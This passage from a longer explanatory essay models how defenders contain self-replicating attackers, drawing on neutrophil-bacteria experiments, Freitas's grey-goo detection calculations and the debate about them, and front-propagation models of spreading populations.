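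Extra defenders matter much more when a defence can barely search its territory. In the example, 90,000 defenders cannot stop one spore. Doubling that number to 180,000 lets the defence eliminate up to 800,000 attackers and tolerate a delay of 13.6 hours. The logarithmic rule applies to a defence that already finds attackers comfortably faster than they multiply.

### Neutrophils against bacteria

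Neutrophils, the most common white blood cells, kill bacteria by swallowing them. They are a good test of the model because researchers can mix known numbers of neutrophils and bacteria, then count the bacteria that survive.

In *A critical concentration of neutrophils is required for effective bacterial killing*, Li, Karlin and colleagues (2002) mixed human neutrophils with *Staphylococcus epidermidis*, a common skin bacterium, in liquid at body temperature. Each millilitre held 100,000 to 10 million neutrophils and 1,000 to 100 million bacteria. They found that the killing rate depended on the concentration of neutrophils, whatever the ratio of neutrophils to bacteria. Earlier researchers had thought that this ratio decided the outcome.

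They described the results with an equation in which bacteria grow at rate g and neutrophils, at concentration p, kill them at rate kp. This is the model above with no handling time, so the number of bacteria falls if p exceeds g/k, just as defenders find a spore in time if D exceeds r/a. The threshold was about 400,000 neutrophils per millilitre, and the review *Neutrophil-Mediated Phagocytosis of Staphylococcus aureus* gives 300,000 to 400,000. Doctors had already found that patients whose count falls below about 500,000 are in danger of fatal blood infections.

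Li, Karlin and colleagues (2004), in *Determination of the Critical Concentration of Neutrophils Required to Block Bacterial Growth*, point out that infected blood rarely contains more than 100 bacteria per millilitre. Even a patient with a dangerously low neutrophil count therefore has 1,000 to 5,000 neutrophils for every bacterium, and one neutrophil can kill about 20 bacteria. According to the model, the bacteria still multiply because the neutrophils are too thinly spread to find them in time.

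The 2004 experiments used gels of fibrin, the protein that forms blood clots, in which neutrophils have to crawl to their targets as they do in tissue. With 400,000 neutrophils per millilitre, the bacteria increased over 90 minutes even when neutrophils outnumbered them 400 to 1. With 4 million per millilitre, the bacteria decreased even when they outnumbered the neutrophils 25 to 1.

Li and colleagues also changed the search rate while leaving almost everything else the same. C5 is a blood protein, and a fragment of it stimulates neutrophils to move. In gels made with serum that lacked C5, neutrophils crawled at about 0.6 micrometres a minute instead of 4, and their killing rate, k, fell to roughly a quarter. The threshold rose from about 660,000 to 1.9 million neutrophils per millilitre. In liquid, where stirring brought neutrophils and bacteria together, neutrophils killed equally well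 without C5, so its absence in the gels had slowed their search without impairing their ability to kill. This is the most direct support for treating search as a separate requirement.

### When the starting number decides

If killing takes time, the threshold should rise as the bacteria become more numerous. In the 2004 measurements it did:

| Setting | Bacteria at the start, per millilitre | Neutrophils needed to stop growth, per millilitre |
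|---|---|---|
| Stirred liquid | 1,000 to 10 million | about 400,000 |
| Fibrin gel | 1,000 to 1 million | 1.1 to 1.3 million |
| Fibrin gel | 10 million | 2.2 million |
| Fibrin gel | 100 million | 4.2 million |
| Rabbit skin | 57 million | 4.3 to 7.7 million |

The gel results allow a rough check on the model. If handling time alone explains the drop in killing rate, the drop at 10 million bacteria implies that a neutrophil needs about five minutes per bacterium, and the drop at 100 million implies a little under three. The two figures should be equal, but agreement within a factor of two is tolerable because the number of bacteria changed during each run. Li and colleagues offered another possible explanation, which cannot be ruled out from their data, that dense bacteria release substances that inhibit or poison neutrophils.

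Li and colleagues took the figures for rabbit skin from another group's older experiments and reanalysed them. In normal rabbits, *E. coli* bacteria injected into the skin roughly doubled in the first hour, from 57 million to 110 million per millilitre, then stopped increasing in the second hour as large numbers of neutrophils arrived. Li and colleagues calculated a threshold of 7.7 million neutrophils per millilitre for the second hour. Its match with the measured average is circular, because they had calculated the killing rate from the same hour's data. Data from the third hour gave 7.6 million, which is better evidence, but data from the first hour gave only 4.3 million. In rabbits whose neutrophils had been depleted by a drug, the bacteria never stopped growing, so the evidence that a threshold exists is stronger than the evidence for its value.

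Malka, Shochat and Rom-Kedar (2010), in *Bistability and Bacterial Infections*, reanalysed the gel results and found that the starting number of bacteria could decide the outcome. At the same concentration of neutrophils, small populations of bacteria shrank and large ones grew. Malka and colleagues called the system bistable, meaning that it can settle into either of two lasting states, here health and full-blown infection, with a critical population size between them. The gel data contradict an alternative they described, in which adding neutrophils gradually lowers the level at which the bacteria settle and the starting number makes no difference.

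Bistability makes a temporary lapse in defence dangerous. Suppose the million defenders in the worked example drop to 50,000 for a while, and the attackers reach 20 million before the missing defenders return. Reversing the attackers' growth now takes 2.1 million defenders, although one million held the territory easily before the lapse. Malka and colleagues suggested that this happens to some chemotherapy patients, who develop severe infections even though their neutrophil count has recovered. They noted that the drug doctors give to stimulate neutrophil production temporarily pushes the count above normal, which would help overcome the effect. The infections are consistent with their theory but don't prove it, since chemotherapy also damages the lining of the gut and lets more bacteria in.

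Two years later, they and others tested the idea with a different bacterium, *Staphylococcus aureus* (Malka, Wolach and colleagues, 2012, *Evidence for bistable bacteria-neutrophil interaction and its clinical implications*). They mixed the bacteria with neutrophils from four healthy volunteers, trying about 20 combinations of starting numbers for each volunteer, and counted the bacteria after an hour. On a chart with neutrophils on the horizontal axis and bacteria on the vertical, a sloping line separated the cases where the bacteria grew from those where they declined. Coin tosses would have had about a one in ten million chance of sorting the cases as well as the best such line. Vertical lines, which would mean that the number of bacteria made no difference, did no better than chance. The ratio of bacteria to neutrophils at the boundary varied at least tenfold, so a fixed ratio did not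 fit either.

Li and colleagues were right that a minimum concentration of neutrophils exists, but above that minimum, the number of bacteria also matters. For very small numbers of bacteria, the average threshold among the four volunteers was 557,000 neutrophils per millilitre, a little higher than the 400,000 reported in 2002. The volunteers' neutrophils differed widely in how well they killed bacteria. When Malka and colleagues simulated chemotherapy patients with these neutrophils, one patient withstood an inflow of bacteria more than 350 times as large as the inflow that overwhelmed another with the same neutrophil count. Four volunteers are too few to show how common such differences are.

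They also reported a case in which a defence looked adequate until it faced a larger attack. A five-year-old boy kept falling ill, but his neutrophils killed about 76 per cent of the bacteria in a standard test, more than doctors would expect with the inherited disorder they suspected. When they repeated the test with about five times as many bacteria, his neutrophils killed 11 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for a healthy person's. This is only one comparison in one child, but it fits the model's prediction that defenders with a long handling time cope well until there are too many attackers.

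### Two thresholds in a living body

A living body can recruit more immune cells during an infection, so there is more than one critical size of infection. *Towards modeling phage therapy* (De Boer, Schooley and Perelson, 2026) uses the worked example's equation, in different symbols, to describe lung infections in mice. The data came from experiments in which researchers gave mice increasing doses of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. The mice controlled infections that started below about 10 million bacteria per gram of lung, but larger ones grew out of control.

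A healthy mouse lung has about 2.7 million neutrophils per gram, and inflammation can raise this to about 24 million. De Boer and colleagues estimated that the normal number can control up to 1 million bacteria per gram and the maximum number up to 31 million. By this estimate, nine times as many neutrophils can control 31 times as many bacteria, because the normal number is only just enough to search the tissue.

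In their simulations, however, infections that started above 9 million escaped, even though the full force could have controlled 31 million. The reinforcements take many hours to build up, and by then the bacteria have outgrown them. A defence that has to mobilise can therefore control only a much smaller initial infection than it could if it started at full strength.

Their model also shows how a treatment can succeed without killing every bacterium. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria and multiply inside them. In earlier mouse experiments, phages cured lung infections only if the mice had normal neutrophils that could respond. De Boer and colleagues adopt the explanation that phages reduce the bacterial population to below the critical size, and the neutrophils then kill the rest.

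The individual parameters are much less certain than the thresholds. An earlier fit to the same mouse data put the upper threshold at 67 million bacteria per gram, about twice the new figure. But the earlier fit implies that a neutrophil needs at least 18 minutes per bacterium, while the new one implies well over two hours. Li's gel data gave a few minutes. Where possible, measuring the critical size directly is therefore a safer way to predict when a defence will fail than calculating it from separate estimates of search and handling.

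### Where the model goes wrong

Malka and colleagues intended their version of the model for large, well-mixed populations facing a constant number of defenders. Real attacks often don't meet these conditions, and some of the resulting errors are large.

Chance matters when there are only a few attackers. The equation implies that a single spore always escapes if aD is less than r, but a defender may happen to find it before it copies itself. If attackers copy themselves and meet defenders at random, a single attacker's line dies out with probability aD/r in this case. With 50,000 defenders in the example, that probability is one half, so the lines of ten separate attackers would all die out only about once in a thousand attempts. Chance rarely helps the attackers when the defence is strong. With a million defenders, a lone attacker has about a one in a billion chance of ever having ten living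 descendants at once.

The population in the equation also never reaches zero. It can shrink to a millionth of a bacterium and then grow back. Modellers call such remnants "atto-foxes", after the prefix for a billionth of a billionth. De Boer and colleagues had to add a cut-off so that phages could die out when fewer than one remained in the patient's infected tissue.

A defence that would otherwise be large enough can fail if attackers hide. If each attacker in the example spends 90 per cent of its time where no defender can reach it, the million defenders find attackers at a tenth of the usual rate. That reduces aD from 10 to 1, equal to r, so the defenders can no longer shrink even a small group. If some attackers never leave their hiding place, they multiply there at the full rate r, however many defenders are outside. Bacteria that settle on a medical implant can form clumps before neutrophils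 find them, and the clumps are much harder to kill.

The assumption of even mixing makes the defence look stronger than it is. Suppose that walls divide the example's territory into 1,000 equal compartments with 1,000 defenders in each. The defenders in one compartment have a thousandth of the space to search, so they find a lone attacker as quickly as before. But only 1,000 of them can deal with the attackers there, so the critical size in that compartment is 9,000 instead of 9 million. The attackers reach it in about 9 hours instead of 16. Unless defenders from elsewhere can get in quickly, most of the million can't help at first. How attackers spread from one compartment to the next also depends on distance.

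Crowded defenders can also get in one another's way. In Malka and colleagues' model, the killing rate per neutrophil falls as neutrophils become more numerous. De Boer and colleagues cite evidence for this effect but leave it out of their model for simplicity. With this effect, adding defenders raises the combined search rate only up to a ceiling. If an attacker multiplies faster than that ceiling, no number of defenders can stop it.

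Defenders also die. The equation keeps D constant, which is reasonable for a siege with steady replacements but not for a battle without them. If the million defenders lose a fixed share of their number for each attacker they disable, the critical size falls as follows:

| Defenders lost per attacker disabled | Critical size at the start of the fight |
|---|---|
| None | 9 million |
| 1 in 100 | about 8.1 million |
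| 1 in 10 | about 4 million |
| 1 | about 630,000 |

With one-for-one losses, a million defenders cannot reliably beat even 700,000 attackers. Yudkowsky thought that defenders could sustain such losses against spores, and he was right, because a spore amounts to far fewer than 630,000 attackers. Against a larger group, the defenders must win with at least 100,000 survivors, because fewer could not find the last attackers before they multiply.

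## Detecting the attacker in time: Freitas's calculations for a global attack

A defence large enough to win still loses if nobody notices the attack until the attacker has passed the critical size. How early anyone notices depends on the detection threshold, the smallest attacking population that the defender's sensors can detect. The warning time is how long an unopposed attacker takes to grow from this threshold to the critical size. It follows the same logarithmic rule as the tolerable delay, so it grows only slowly as sensors improve. Detecting a population a thousand times smaller adds about seven replication times, which is about two hours if the attacker's replication time is 1,000 seconds and a week if it is a day.

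Freitas's April 2000 paper is the fullest attempt to calculate how much warning defenders would have of a worldwide attack. Freitas considered several kinds of nanorobot that could destroy the living world, and concluded that vigilant defenders would detect each of them early enough to respond. In the same month, Joy (2000) called some of Drexler's proposed safeguards naive in an essay for *Wired*.

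### Heat gives a fast attacker away

Freitas estimated that the smallest robot able to live off plants and animals would have about 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to replicate. The descendants of one such robot could consume all life on Earth in a little over two hours if replication time were the only limit.

Waste heat would slow them down. Freitas expected the robots to release about 100 megajoules (MJ) for each kilogram of new robots, roughly the heat from burning five kilograms of wood. A kilogram of robots that copies itself in 100 seconds therefore gives off a million watts. To see what this does to the planet, he balanced the heat that the Earth receives against the heat it radiates into space:

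P_sun + P_attackers = 4πR²εσT⁴

Here R is the Earth's radius, T is its surface temperature in kelvin, σ is a physical constant and ε, which Freitas set at 0.97, measures how well the surface radiates. Sunlight supplies 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts, which gives a temperature of 281 K, or 8 °C. An extra 10¹⁶ watts raises it by about 4 °C, which he took to be near the smallest rise that climate scientists would notice at once.

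Attackers that hold their heat below some limit cannot keep growing exponentially. They can add only the same mass every hour, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Freitas calculated how long the last doubling would take:

| Warming the attackers cause | 100 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | about 20 months | 8 weeks | 14 hours |
| 19 °C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
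| Enough to boil water | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

At 100 MJ/kg, an attacker slow enough to cause only 4 °C of warming gives defenders many months to find it by means other than its heat. Defenders can detect a faster attacker by the heat it produces.

The times in the table are too long by Freitas's own figures. They assume that the last doubling releases 100 MJ for every kilogram of living matter on Earth, or 5 × 10²³ joules. But he defined the 100 MJ as the heat from making a kilogram of robots, and the available carbon limits the robots' total mass to less than a quarter of the mass they consume. Elsewhere in the paper he calculated that burning all living matter on Earth would release only about 10²³ joules. At 10¹⁶ watts, the Earth would shed that much heat in about four months. That is still a long warning for a defence that is ready to act, so the error weakens his argument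 but does not refute it.

A fast attacker would also finish before the climate responded. Given Freitas's figure for the heat capacity of the atmosphere, an extra 10¹⁶ watts would take more than three weeks to warm the air by 4 °C. A useful alarm for an attacker that replicates every 100 seconds therefore has to detect hot spots on the ground. A kilogram of these robots would glow in the infrared like a sizeable fire about 38 minutes before their descendants gave off 10¹⁶ watts.

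### Could an attacker run cooler?

The figure of 100 MJ/kg comes from Drexler, who gave it for chemistry not designed mainly to save energy. He also thought 0.1 MJ/kg might be possible in theory, if someone could develop reliable reactions that waste almost no energy. The last column of the table shows how much depends on the energy figure. Freitas replied that nobody had a design that efficient, and that a robot able to digest every kind of living material would need complex and probably wasteful machinery. According to University of Toronto Magazine, Drexler and Phoenix made a related argument in 2004, that natural chemicals are too varied for runaway replication.

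Hal Finney, who had taken part in the 1997 debate, criticised the paper on the same mailing list in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000). He objected that an attacker trying to stay hidden would be designed to save energy, so Drexler's figure for designs that ignore energy efficiency hardly applies. He pointed out that plants already do better, since by Freitas's estimate they release 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon they capture. At 10 MJ/kg, a scenario that Freitas expected to last seven months would take three weeks.

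Robert Bradbury, who had argued with Freitas over drafts of the paper, defended it in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000). He knew of no evidence that a machine could be both fast and very efficient. Reactions that waste little energy have to run slowly, and living things save energy by letting molecules drift into place. An attacker that gave off less heat by taking weeks to make each copy would still give its victims weeks of warning.

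Bradbury's trade-off is sound in principle, but neither he nor Freitas calculated the point at which it becomes significant. Freitas and Merkle later estimated that the bacterium *E. coli* uses about 48 MJ for each kilogram of new cells, and the fastest bacteria copy themselves in 15 to 20 minutes, so a fast replicator could probably use less than 100 MJ/kg. Halving the heat would halve the warning, but only a replicator close to Drexler's theoretical minimum would eliminate it, and nobody has shown that a robot could be that efficient while working quickly.

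Peter McCluskey, who also took part in the 1997 debate, found a gap in Freitas's argument that does not depend on better chemistry. Freitas counted the heat from turning living matter into robots, but robots could also kill a forest by just cutting it up. McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, suggested that attackers might convert a tenth of what they destroyed and leave the rest for later, which would spread the damage about ten times as fast for the same heat. He thought the limit should be calculated from the least energy needed to kill. Freitas's paper has no such calculation, so his heat limit is much less informative about attackers that destroy living matter without converting most of it.

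### An attack through the air

Freitas's most dangerous case is a dust of solar-powered robots that float in the air and build copies of themselves from atmospheric gases. The air contains hardly any silicon, sulphur or phosphorus, so the robots would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Freitas thought such robots would be very difficult to build. These four elements made up 91 per cent of one published design for nanoscale machine parts, but less than 40 per cent of each of two others.

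Smaller robots copy themselves faster because they have more surface area per unit of mass for gathering light and carbon dioxide. But ultraviolet light breaks chemical bonds, so each robot needs a shield, which limits how small it can be. Freitas calculated a radius of 275 nanometres, most of it shield, and a replication time of 2,750 seconds, or about 46 minutes.

The descendants of one such robot would block 1 per cent of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after 2 days. Freitas took 1 per cent as the smallest dimming that instruments of the time could detect. A hundredfold increase takes ln(100), or 4.6, replication times, so detection at that point would give about 3.5 hours of warning.

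His assumptions make this figure too low. He assumed the robots would block all sunlight once their combined cross-section equalled the Earth's surface, but many would float in one another's shadow, and about 37 per cent of the light would still get through. His estimate of the available solar energy also implies that a robot this size would take roughly 3,000 to 15,000 seconds to replicate, which would give 4 to 19 hours of warning. Even that range is too low, because it assumes noon sunlight, and half the planet is dark at any moment.

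Yudkowsky saw an error in the other direction in Freitas's assumption that a robot fails as soon as radiation breaks a single bond, or a hundred in one variant. The assumption is cautious when the aim is to prove that nanorobots can work, but it risks underestimating how fast they could spread. Any working design would have to tolerate many faults. Hardier robots could use thinner shields and so be smaller, and halving their size would roughly halve both the replication time and the warning time.

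More sensitive instruments would help, though not enough to make a slow response safe. Monitors in the clean rooms of chip factories could already count about 10 dust particles per cubic metre. Freitas suggested that better monitors might detect the attack at less than a hundred-millionth of its final size, which would extend the warning from 3.5 hours to about 14. But each cubic metre of air would then contain only about five attackers, and even quiet country air holds 20 million dust particles per cubic metre, so the monitor would have to pick out one particle in four million.

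### A net around the world

Freitas proposed cleaning the air with small robots that do not replicate, each carrying a piece of extremely fine net. A million sites, about one per town, would each launch 88 kilograms of robots. Together, the nets would cover the planet and sink through the atmosphere at 10 centimetres a second, so one sweep would take about 24 hours.

The attackers would darken the sky long before the sweep ended. Freitas thought the defenders could still catch up, because the attackers would stop growing exponentially once they were using all the available sunlight. They would then add a constant 140,000 tonnes a second, and would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air.

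Even at a constant rate, the attackers would add as much dust every 2,750 seconds as it took to darken the sky in the first place. If the defenders started sweeping at the first 1 per cent of dimming, they would have to collect about 28 times that original amount by the time they finished. Freitas gave each defender a sack sized for an equal share of the original amount, but noted that a defender could in theory fold its whole piece of net into a sack 28 times as large. The dust would then only just fit, and only if the defenders launched without delay.

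Clearing the sky would also let the light back in, so any attackers that slipped through could multiply exponentially again, by a factor of about 40 trillion in the 24 hours before the next sweep was complete. Daily sweeps would therefore have to miss fewer than one attacker in 40 trillion. Finney found the net unpromising because the defenders would have to start again if they missed any. Attackers could also escape the net inside people and animals. Freitas estimated that, at the point of 1 per cent dimming, each person's lungs would hold about 10,000 of them and the world's insects would hold about 10¹⁶ in total. He accepted that the defenders would have to inspect or quarantine insects and birds passing through the net.

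Freitas mentioned an alternative that deserves more attention than the daily sweep. With 10,000 times as much net, moving through the air at a hundredth of the speed, the defenders could filter the whole atmosphere every 15 minutes for the same power. The attackers' number would grow by only about 37 per cent between sweeps, so each sweep would need to catch just over a quarter of them. As with the neutrophils in the previous section, searching faster than the attacker multiplies matters far more than catching every attacker in each sweep. The net alone would weigh about 44 million tonnes, and the defenders would need to have it ready before the attack.

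### Building quietly, then destroying

Freitas thought a deliberate attack would be harder to stop than an accident. He expected it to have two phases. In the build phase, the attackers multiply as stealthily as they can. In the second phase, once there are enough of them, they stop copying themselves and only destroy.

If both sides have equal technology, he argued, defenders have three advantages during the build phase:

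- **Preparation:** they can make overwhelming numbers of defenders in advance and put them where they will be needed.
- **Efficiency:** attackers have to copy themselves while hiding or fighting, but defenders only have to fight.
- **Leverage:** disabling a machine is cheaper than building one.

Freitas wanted defenders to strike during the build phase, because only preparation remains fully effective in the destroy phase. This requires them to detect the build phase.

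Heat is a poor guide to the number of attackers if they replicate slowly, because it depends on how fast they are building in total. If building each kilogram releases 100 MJ, attackers with a replication time of 100 seconds give off 10¹⁶ watts when they weigh 10 million tonnes. With a replication time of a day, they give off that much only when they weigh almost 9 billion tonnes. A single robot's descendants could reach that mass in ten weeks, and the heat from building would end when they stopped copying themselves.

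Defenders would have to find such an attacker by taking samples. Nine billion tonnes is more than 50 grams for every square metre of land, so sampling should reveal it easily. Freitas also estimated that plants would regrow what the attacker ate unless it consumed somewhere between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the living world each year. But an attacker could eat more slowly than this if it were only building up its numbers before striking.

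An attacker could also build up its replicators away from living things. Freitas considered robots that grow on the seabed, using the carbon in methane deposits and dissolved carbon dioxide, before they move onto land. He calculated that instruments could detect their warmth once their total mass reached 20,000 tonnes, when they would have used less than a billionth of the carbon. But a billionfold increase takes only 30 doublings, or less than six hours at the replication time of 1,000 seconds he assumed, if supplies of energy and material can keep up. He also assumed that heat spreads through the water by conduction alone, whereas real currents would carry it away and make the warming harder to detect.

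Yudkowsky thought the analysis underestimated how cunning attackers could be. He wrote that a password check can reject wrong passwords almost perfectly, but this does not make the internet secure. Real attackers would try to avoid capture, and if patrols in the body can detect them, they can detect the patrols and hide. Bradbury answered that an attacker has less time to reproduce if it spends time hiding. Machines this small would usually have to touch to detect each other, so both would know at the same moment, but the defender could call for help and an isolated attacker could not. This is a good answer for a spore, but it does not address the flaws Yudkowsky had in mind in the defenders' recognition system, which an attacker could exploit everywhere at once.

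### Inspecting every cell

Freitas calculated what it would take to look for attackers directly, first in one human body and then in every living thing except bacteria. In both cases, a monitoring robot enters each cell and examines it for 100 seconds. The number of monitoring robots needed is the number of cells multiplied by 100 seconds and divided by the time between visits. The last two rows of the table, which are not his, assume a lone attacker that takes 1,000 seconds to replicate.

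| | One human body | All plants, animals and fungi |
|---|---|---|
| Cells to inspect | 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Each cell inspected | once a day | once a year |
| Monitors needed | 10¹¹ | 10²¹ |
| Attackers present at the first find | about 100 | about 30,000 |
| Time from release to the first find | about 1.3 hours | about 3 hours |

The monitors for a body would take up less than a cubic centimetre. Freitas calculated that monitors for the living world would take up about 1,000 cubic metres, less than half an Olympic swimming pool, and use about 10 gigawatts, which he estimated was 0.1 per cent of the power people used at the time.

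Freitas claimed that this surveillance would detect a milligram of attackers in the body, about 100 million robots, in roughly a millisecond. A full round of inspections takes a day, or about 100,000 seconds, so the monitors would come across one of the 100 million attackers every millisecond on average. But each inspection takes 100 seconds. If a monitor must finish its inspection before it can recognise an attacker, the first alarm comes about 100 seconds after the attackers arrive, 100,000 times as long as he claimed. His figure is right only if a monitor recognises an attacker on contact. About 100,000 monitors would be inside infected cells at any moment, and one of them would probably bump into an attacker almost at once.

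Even the slower figure would be impressive, and the table suggests that the surveillance would work well for raising an alarm. Monitors will probably first find an attacker when there are about T/τ of them, where T is the time between visits and τ is the replication time. Inspecting cells once a year instead of once a day therefore lets the attackers become about 300 times as numerous before they are detected, but delays the alarm by only an hour and a half.

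Eliminating the attackers is much harder than noticing them. A monitor on its daily round reaches any given attacker about once every 100,000 seconds, which is long enough for the attacker to replicate a hundred times. To shrink even a small infection, the defenders would have to search the infected tissue more than a hundred times as often as the routine patrols do. Freitas wrote of a massive and immediate "immune" response but did not calculate how many defenders it would need or how quickly they could arrive.

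Freitas also overestimates the time available to respond. He calculated that 5 trillion attackers, together weighing about 40 grams, could kill a person in one second by boring through tissue, and that a milligram would need about 60 years, but the second figure holds only if the milligram stops multiplying. With a replication time of 1,000 seconds and enough raw material, it would grow to 40 grams in about three hours. The estimate also assumes that attackers must destroy a tenth of the body to kill someone, although damage to a vital organ can kill with far less destruction.

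### False alarms

A monitor also has to leave healthy cells alone. Freitas listed many harmless things that defenders might mistake for attackers, including spores, bacteria, dust and plankton. In his seabed example, when the robots were detected, the lowest millimetre of water would contain about as many natural cells as robots. He recommended research on distinguishing attackers from harmless things but did not estimate how often his monitors would be wrong.

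The worldwide system's inspections would have to be almost free of error. It would complete about 10¹⁹ of them every second, so if one in a trillion gave a false alarm, there would be 10 million false alarms a second. A system that responded to each with force would threaten the life it was meant to protect. In one human body, the same error rate would produce about 100 false alarms a day.

Requiring a second monitor to confirm each alarm would solve much of this problem. Confirmation would add a few minutes' delay, but if the two monitors' errors were independent, it would cut the worldwide rate to about one false alarm a day. The errors might not be independent, though. An unusual but harmless cell could trigger false alarms in every monitor of the same design, and an attacker could scatter harmless decoys to set off alarms. Confirmation therefore works best when the second monitor checks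 something different from the first.

### Would the shield come after the threat?

Finney's main objection was that the defence could come too late. He argued that robots able to enter every cell on Earth and fight off intruders would be among the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable, and that grey goo could have "wiped out the world ten times over" before anyone could build them. He also thought Freitas's assumptions were mismatched, because the defenders can inspect every cell on the planet while the attackers are less efficient than green plants. Yudkowsky agreed with him.

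Bradbury replied that a defence does not have to begin with cell inspectors. Existing infrared sensors could already detect very small hot spots, and other instruments could track gases in the air. Governments could point space telescopes at the Earth if they suspected an attack. The monitors would become more sophisticated as attackers did. With enough monitoring, he thought, people would know the day anyone released such robots.

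Finney answered that he had meant the cell-by-cell shield, and that heat sensors would not help against an attacker that had scattered very widely before it started to grow, because no single site would stand out. He estimated that the attackers' total heat output would take six or seven doublings, or about ten minutes, to rise from the level that warms the planet by 4 °C to the level that boils water. A rounding error made this estimate too optimistic, and the true number is about five doublings. The temperature would lag behind the heat output, but the attackers would multiply just as fast.

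Bradbury said that deserts, polar regions and oceans have too little living matter for such growth, and that defenders could destroy the hot spots elsewhere from space or from the ground. Finney thought this might work for a few hundred hot spots, but not for millions or billions. Better sensors would help little, because the attackers would have been undetectable a few minutes or an hour earlier.

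Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, doubted that remote sensors would suffice, since they can detect only things in their line of sight. He wanted a network of sensors and defenders spread over the whole landscape, and expected it to take a long time to develop and debug. Bradbury accepted that a precise defence might not be ready in time. Defenders could then burn the infected region, with nuclear weapons as a last resort, while some people sheltered in places like the Cheyenne Mountain bunker in Colorado. That would save a few groups of people, but would save a society only if the infected region were small.

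Bradbury was right that detection can start long before advanced nanotechnology exists, which answers part of Finney's objection. The rest of it still holds, because an alarm is useful only if someone can respond to it. McCluskey made this point with AIDS, wildfires and military invasions, which can all do great harm even when people notice them early. At first, the available response would be to heat sites that somebody has identified, which could deal with an accident at a known laboratory but not with an attack at a billion sites.

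### Preparing before the threat exists

Freitas later found preliminary evidence that the threat might never arrive in this form. The Lifeboat Foundation (2008), a non-profit that promotes defences against nanoweapons and was raising money for him to investigate further, reported that building diamond structures atom by atom may be too unreliable at ordinary temperatures to sustain microscopic replicators. The 2026 experiments that removed single silicon atoms took place at −196 °C and below, so they do not show whether this kind of building would be reliable enough at ordinary temperatures.

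If he is right, the defender gains a large advantage. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's description of the study, a factory could still assemble larger parts at room temperature once the smallest ones existed, and medical robots that do no atom-by-atom building would work normally in the body. People could therefore make defenders in refrigerated factories, while attackers could not copy themselves in the wild.

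In 2000 Freitas made three proposals. The first was an immediate international moratorium on experiments with artificial replicators that forage for themselves, except in software simulations. The second was for satellites to watch the whole Earth continuously in the infrared, so that any new hot spot that grew quickly could be investigated. The third was a long-term research programme on defence, which would eventually include sampling land, sea and air for nanorobots.

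Yudkowsky preferred voluntary guidelines to the moratorium, because he feared the publicity would lead to a ban on all nanotechnology. Bradbury thought governments could not ban tools made from common materials, but he favoured treaties and suggested that international teams develop defences in the open. The satellites are the easiest of Freitas's proposals to justify, because they do not depend on nanotechnology and would have other uses, such as monitoring the climate and vegetation.

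Freitas and Merkle repeated the case for monitoring and for placing defences in advance, and compared future emergency services to those for fires. A household extinguisher deals with a burning pan, the fire brigade with a burning building, and a fleet of aircraft with a burning forest. This works because the larger equipment usually arrives before the fire grows too large for it. An attacker with a replication time of 1,000 seconds would multiply 37-fold in the hour a crew spent travelling, so the heavy equipment would already have to be in place.

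## Fronts, long jumps and many release points: how geography changes the contest

The equation for the critical size assumes that any attacker can appear anywhere. Most real attackers have to travel from where they start, and those that spread only to neighbouring ground are much easier to contain. They have little left to convert in the middle of an occupied area, so nearly all the growth happens at the edge. Freitas noted that replicators active only at the perimeter may grow polynomially, in proportion to a fixed power of time such as its square, which is much slower than exponential growth in the long run.

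### How fast a front advances

Suppose attackers multiply at rate r and wander at random. The rate of random dispersal, κ (kappa), measures how quickly they scatter: after time t, the average squared distance of an attacker from its starting point is 4κt. If N₀ attackers start at one point, their density at distance x is

N₀/(4πκt) × e^(rt − x²/4κt)

Growth raises the density everywhere, but the density still falls with distance. The front lies roughly where the growth and distance terms in the exponent cancel, at x = 2√(rκ) × t, so it advances at a constant speed of 2√(rκ). The statistician R. A. Fisher derived this speed for a gene spreading through a population in *The Wave of Advance of Advantageous Genes* (1937). Crowding behind the front does not change the speed, which depends on how fast the few attackers ahead of the front multiply.

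The occupied area, πx², grows with the square of time, but the length of the front grows only in proportion to time. When the radius doubles from 100 to 200 kilometres, the area quadruples from about 31,000 to 126,000 square kilometres, and the front doubles from about 630 to 1,260 kilometres. Defenders therefore need twice as many people if they guard the front, but four times as many if they have to fight everywhere. Doubling the growth rate r speeds up the front by only 41 per cent, so growth also matters less than it does for an attacker that mixes freely.

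J. G. Skellam showed this pattern in *Random Dispersal in Theoretical Populations* (1951), using records of the muskrat, a North American rodent that spread across central Europe after a landowner near Prague brought in a handful in 1905. Because the edge of its range was irregular, Skellam plotted the square root of the occupied area against time. The plot should be a straight line if the front moves at constant speed.

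| Year | Years since 1905 | Area, km² | Square root of area, km | Square root per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 4 | about 5,400 | 73 | 18 |
| 1915 | 10 | about 38,000 | 195 | 19 |
| 1920 | 15 | about 79,000 | 281 | 19 |
| 1927 | 22 | about 200,000 | 447 | 20 |

The last column hardly changes. If the range had been a circle, its edge would have advanced about 11 kilometres a year.

### Holding a front

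The strays ahead of a front are spores, so defenders there only need to find them before they multiply. If D defenders with search rate a patrol the ground ahead, the front's speed falls to 2√((r − aD)κ), and the front stops when aD equals r. This is the same condition as for eliminating a small group, but the defenders have to meet it only in a strip ahead of the front.

The strip must be wide, because attackers keep wandering in from behind the front. If defenders make the population inside it shrink at rate d, the density of attackers falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, over each distance of √(κ/d). For an animal that advances 11 kilometres a year, with r and d both set at 1 per year for illustration, this distance is 5.5 kilometres. A strip 50 kilometres wide then reduces the density about 9,000-fold, and a strip 100 kilometres wide, at twice the cost, squares that reduction to almost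 80 million-fold.

All of this assumes that attackers move in many short steps. Neither strip would slow an attacker that can travel 150 kilometres in one jump.

### Long jumps

Skellam also noted that oaks spread across Britain after the last ice age much faster than acorns falling near their parent trees would allow, and he concluded that animals such as rooks must have carried some of them. A rare long jump can matter more than thousands of short ones, because it starts a new circle of growth far ahead of the old front. If the chance of a jump falls more slowly than exponentially with distance, the front keeps accelerating.

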